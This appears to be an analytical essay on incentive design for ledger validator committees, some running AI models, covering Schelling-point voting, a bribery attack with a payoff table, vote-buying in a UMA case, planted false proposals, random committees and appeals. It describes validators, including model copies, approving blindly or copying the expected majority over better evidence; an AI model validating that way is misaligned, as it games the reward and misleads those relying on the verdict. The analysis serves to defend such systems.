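Ledgers pay validators for matching each other's votes because the ledgers often have no independent record of the right answer. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who can't communicate can still coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, now called a *Schelling point*. The designers hope that when validators vote in secret, the truth will be the option that stands out.

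jmlago gives the example of validators who have to say whether the dog in a photo is black. The photo is the only thing they share, so the safest way to match strangers is to report what it shows. He considers only one other natural Schelling point, which is not voting at all, and says that the fees rule it out.

But "always approve" also stands out if nearly all proposals pass, and it takes no effort to work out. Rewarding validators for matching each other can even penalize one for having better evidence. Suppose four warehouse validators read 51 on the misprinted delivery note and the fifth also has the scanner's count of 15. The fifth will earn more by approving 51, because it can predict what the others will see.

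A briber can exploit the same rewards. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described an attack in which the briber promises to compensate anyone who votes for a false answer *if that answer loses*. Suppose matching the outcome earns 1, there is no penalty, and the promised bribe is 1.1. A validator's payoffs are:

| Vote | If the true answer wins | If the false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
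| True | 1 | 0 |
| False | 1.1 | 1 |

Voting for the false answer pays more whether or not that answer wins. If every validator accepts the offer, the false answer wins and the briber pays nothing. The briber only has to make the promise credible, for example by locking the money in a contract that pays out automatically. A penalty of 10 raises the necessary bribe to just over 11 per validator, but the briber still pays nothing if the attack succeeds.

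Validators might refuse a bribe because a corrupted ledger would reduce the value of their own stakes. This deters large holders, but a small validator may reason that its single vote won't change the price. jmlago argues that anonymity and short voting periods make collusion impractical, but he doesn't discuss bribery. A public offer requires no coordination among validators, and once they reveal their votes, the ledger shows who qualifies for payment.

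An attacker can also buy votes by accumulating tokens. In March 2025, UMA's token holders decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries hadn't concluded one. Polymarket users had traded about $7 million on that question. According to press reports, a single holder cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the question, but issued no refunds.

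Other holders must have voted the same way, because a quarter of the votes isn't a majority. UMA rewards voters who side with the majority, so anyone who expects a large holder to vote "yes" has a reason to do the same. The case also shows the problem with judging models by UMA's decisions, since a model that answered "no" would have counted as wrong.

### Planted proposals and random committees

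The system can discourage blind approval by planting proposals already known to be false. A validator that approves one loses *S* whatever the others do. Truebit, a 2017 design for checking computations on a blockchain, uses deliberate errors in a similar way.

The planted proposals have to outnumber the real bad ones. Suppose everyone else approves blindly and a validator finds a bad proposal. If it is planted, rejecting it earns the reward. If it is real, rejecting it puts the validator in the minority. Let *t* be the share of all proposals that are planted. Checking and voting honestly pays if

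*c* < [*t* − (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)](*r* + *S*).

If 5% of the real proposals are bad, planting has no effect until the planted share *t* reaches about 4.8%. When *t* is 10%, checking is worthwhile for a validator if it costs less than 0.055 without a penalty, or less than 0.605 with a penalty of 10. Planting at that rate is a strong remedy, but a tenth of the validators' work then produces nothing. The planted proposals must also look real, which is difficult on a public ledger where everyone can study past ones.

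A ledger could also require validators to prove that they ran the model. According to the project's own account in Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, Gensyn's software produces identical results on any supported hardware and issues a receipt that lets anyone repeat the run. Requiring such receipts would let the ledger reject votes from validators that had not run the model. But if every validator runs the same model on the same input and gets an identical result, the committee can confirm only that the computation was done properly and cannot offer a second opinion.

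Random selection makes it harder for an attacker to control a committee. An attacker with 20% of the selection weight would hold a majority of a five-member committee about 5.8% of the time, and of a 23-member committee about 0.06% of the time. Five members are too few if the attacker can keep trying, since 12 attempts would give it about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Random selection offers little protection against bribery, because an attacker can offer to pay whoever is selected.

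### Appeals to a larger committee

Appeals are a remedy for an unlucky draw of validators. If an attacker happens to control three of the first five, a larger committee will probably overrule them. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* requires appellants to post a bond, which they may lose if they are wrong, and rewards them if they are right. The number of validators doubles each round, so starting from five, all 1,000 would be involved after eight appeals.

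GenLayer's documents differ on which validators make up the larger committee. In one, a new set of validators decides the appeal, while in another, new validators join the original group. In the second case, if the original five all approved a proposal and keep their votes, five new validators can at most produce a tie.

An appeal also depends on someone noticing the error, and that person has to pay for a check too. Even ignoring the cost of the check, if the bond and the reward are equal, an appeal is profitable on average only when its chance of winning is above one-half. Someone who knows that only 15 pumps arrived may still not appeal if they expect the next committee to read the same note and reach the same conclusion.

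jmlago claims that copies of one model vote independently if each uses a different random seed. This is true only in a narrow sense. On any one proposal, the copies' votes are like separate tosses of the same biased coin. If the model tends to approve that particular bad proposal, they all share the tendency. In Li and Hai's measurements, repeated samples from one model erred on almost exactly the same items.

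By the jury theorem, appealing to a larger committee that runs the same model makes rejection of a bad proposal more likely only if each run is more likely than not to reject it. If each run is more likely to approve the proposal, the appeal makes the mistake more certain. Adding runs averages out random variation between them but does not remove the model's bias, so enlarging the committee can reduce the error rate only to a certain point.

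jmlago accepts a version of this point. In his use of the jury theorem, *p* is the probability that a validator votes with the eventual majority, not the probability that it is right. He concludes that the committee converges on the majority view of its validators, which may or may not match reality. That is a much weaker claim than the one in GenLayer's documentation. He suggests giving validators different roles, such as a sceptical lawyer or a financial auditor, to reduce shared bias, but offers no measurements, and varying the prompts didn't help in Nitarach's maths experiment.

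GenLayer describes its validators as running diverse models, which should help somewhat. But paying validators to match the majority encourages each operator to choose the model most others use, so the rewards may gradually reduce that diversity. Appeals would be more useful if the person appealing could submit evidence that the first committee hadn't seen, such as the scanner's count of 15 pumps.
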